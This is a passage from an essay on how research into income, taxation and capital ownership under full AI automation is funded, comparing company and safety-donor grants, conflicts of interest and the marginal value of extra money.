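| Existential risk | 1 | How much to spend on AI safety |

That makes two chapters out of sixteen. A more generous count would include two others, judging by the chapter summaries in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton show how workers in countries that import AI could lose their jobs and then pay monopoly prices for the AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, in which case it would matter a great deal who controlled the AI. But none of the four chapters is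 mainly about how private fortunes would grow or who would hold the shares.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the same editors (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), lists open questions under nine "Grand Challenges", including income distribution and decision-making power. So the editors consider the subject important, but finished work on it is scarce.

The funders' own choices follow a similar pattern.

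| Funder | What it chose | About income, taxes or ownership if AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | 19 studies | 0 |
| Google | 8 researchers | 0, though one studies inequality |
| Microsoft | 15 projects | 0 |
| Anthropic's fund | 5 priorities | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 areas | 1 |
| OpenAI's policy grants | 14 projects | 3 |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI gave the 14 projects $1 million in total, an average of about $71,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. One project compares employee ownership, social wealth funds and other ways for people to own productive assets. Another, at the Tax Foundation, examines how AI could change the balance between taxes on labor and capital. A third is a network of working groups on public finance and welfare under different AI scenarios. All three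 are short policy projects that will report in 2027, and it is hard to guess whether they will cover full automation in much depth.

Most of the large company money will probably go to experiments, which are poorly suited to this question. Suppose Anthropic paid for a trial that gave 5,000 people shares worth $20,000 each. The trial would show whether they sold the shares, which matters because Growiec and colleagues expect basic capital to work only if people can't sell it. But the rest of the economy would stay as it was, so the trial couldn't show what return capital would earn once almost everyone lived on it, or whether the biggest owners would pull further ahead. Economists can explore those questions only with models like Trammell and Patel's, which take a few people's time and cost far less than Anthropic's $1 million minimum.

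The claim that distribution is less neglected is right about jobs but so far mostly wrong about full automation. It also isn't a reason to favor growth research over research on ownership, since both have few funders outside the safety donors' circle. None of the sixteen chapters is mainly about whether growth could become explosive, and Benjamin Jones's chapter on research bottlenecks gives reasons to doubt that it could.

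### Research paid for by the companies it is about

If AI companies pay for most research on who should receive the profits from AI, researchers may hesitate to reach conclusions that would cost those companies money. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) discusses this problem, which the economist Stephen Kinsella raised. Kinsella is fairly hopeful because he thinks every orthodoxy develops blind spots, and the questions company-funded economists neglect may eventually produce challengers. The blog is gloomier and calls most economists little better than "scribes for hire".

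AI companies haven't avoided the question of taxing capital. In June, Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Anthropic has also offered to fund comparisons of different ways to tax capital, which it probably wouldn't do if it wanted to bury the question. But none of its five priorities covers antitrust or limits on what one company may control, so its fund could produce a lot of evidence on how to compensate people and very little on whether a few companies should own so much.

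Companies also control data that economists want. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, quotes the economist Luigi Zingales as saying that access to a firm's private data "can make a researcher's career". An economist who hopes to get more data from a company has a reason to be careful about criticizing it, even if no one there asks for a favor.

Terms vary widely between programs. OpenAI (2026) offers outside researchers $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and data on how people use its products. The researchers control the design and analysis, but they must share interim findings and coordinate publication through an OpenAI review. OpenAI gives accuracy, privacy, the law and "appropriate context" as the reasons. The first three are ordinary conditions for using private data, but a company could cite "appropriate context" to soften almost any result it disliked.

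Google doesn't restrict how researchers use its money. Schmidt Sciences had leading economists such as David Autor and Daron Acemoglu help choose its grantees, which makes favoritism less likely. Anthropic prefers partners who will publish findings at key milestones, so an unwelcome result would be harder to hold back until the end. These safeguards mostly protect the findings, and the funders still decide which questions get money, although Google's grantees can spend theirs on other things.

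A researcher who left OpenAI accused the company of suppressing economic research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded the work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading developer of AI it was also expected to take responsibility for outcomes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Kwon's reasoning explains why a developer might hesitate to publish a discouraging result that a university would release.

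Critics of safety philanthropy have a related complaint, that donors with an unusual outlook decide what everyone studies. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) treat both problems as conflicts of interest, which they define to include ideological as well as financial stakes. They ran a randomized survey of economists and the US public on how an author's conflicts affect the credibility of economic research.

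Company funding creates a more serious conflict of interest here than safety donors' funding does. Coefficient Giving would lose very little if a grantee proved that governments should tax AI profits at 80%, while Anthropic could lose a large part of its value. Safety donors also influence research mostly by choosing which questions and people to fund, but a company can do that and control the data too. Some safety donors have made money from AI companies, so the difference is one of degree.

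Safety donors and AI companies could also share a bias. A safety donor has reason to take very powerful AI seriously because the case for its grants depends on it, and an AI company has reason to do so because investors like the idea. Neither is likely to look for evidence that AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology. Funders with no stake in whether AI becomes very powerful would be a useful check, but Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation both fund the NBER program behind *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and Chatterji co-wrote one of the chapters.

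The field has so few experts that their ties to AI companies matter. Restrepo, Imas and Korinek all have such ties. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Google and Anthropic have hired three prominent economics professors since May 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs. These ties don't show that anyone's results are wrong, and the extreme scenario in Korinek's paper for Anthropic does little to promote AI. But a government that wanted an independent review of a tax on AI companies could have trouble finding reviewers with no ties to the industry.

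The companies' plans to give money away have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund would work a bit like insurance for workers, since it would be largest in the futures where AI companies earn the most. But Anthropic would own the fund outright, so the people it helped would depend on the company's decisions and have no claim of their own.

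### What another $10 million would add

The usual reason to prefer a neglected field is that the first projects in it are the most valuable. A simple way to express this is to assume that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good:

benefit = importance × 100 × ln(new budget / old budget)

Research on ownership after full automation might amount to a $20 million field, though that figure is a guess. By comparison, the combined 2025 spending of the three safety donors in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* comes to $495 million.

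| An extra $10 million | Field of $20 million | Field of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the budget | 50% | 2% |
| Benefit if both fields are equally important | 41 | 2 |
| Benefit if the larger field is 25 times as important | 41 | 50 |
| The same, if another funder first adds $40 million to the smaller field | 15 | 50 |

If the two fields were equally important, the extra money would do about 20 times as much good in the small one. The large field is therefore still the better choice if it is more than about 20 times as important, and many safety donors would say that preventing extinction is at least that much more important than studying who owns capital. Someone who thinks concentrated ownership could itself lead to a catastrophe would put the ratio much lower, and for them the small field could easily be the better choice.

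The $40 million in the last row is what Anthropic's fund would give to its priority on ownership under an even split. If that money went to the same research as a safety donor's $10 million, it would cut the value of the donor's money by more than 60%. It seems likely to go to experiments instead, which would reduce that value much less.

A field can also be small for reasons that more money won't fix. The questions may be too hard to answer with existing data and theory, as Imas's and Trammell's doubts suggest, or there may be too few people to do the work. With $10 million, a donor could make about 90 grants the size of the one Korinek received from the Future of Life Institute, but it would be hard to name 90 economists who have worked on full automation. Several of the NBER volume's authors also wrote for a second collection of essays, on much the same subjects, according to McCourt's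 *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*.

The formula leaves out both problems. If the small field could use only $2 million of the $10 million well, the benefit would fall from 41 to about 10, and the larger field would need to be only five times as important to be the better choice. A donor could do better by starting with $1–2 million a year, partly for doctoral students and young economists who might otherwise choose another subject.

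How neglected the subject looks also depends on how broadly one defines it. Ownership after full automation is a tiny field on its own, but it is also a small part of research on AI and the economy, which is very well funded. The narrower definition is more useful here because the results of well-funded studies of banks and taxi drivers don't apply to the questions about ownership. Coefficient Giving's June 2026 call doesn't fill the gap either, since it is mainly for practical work in poorer countries.

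Safety donors would add little by paying for more workplace experiments, and they can't match the companies' budgets for pilots. They could instead pay for theory projects that cost too little for Anthropic's fund, and for research on antitrust and corporate control, which Anthropic left off its list. They could also let outside economists choose the projects and give up any right to review the results. Grantees would then depend less on the AI companies, and the donors' outlook would have less influence on what grantees studied.
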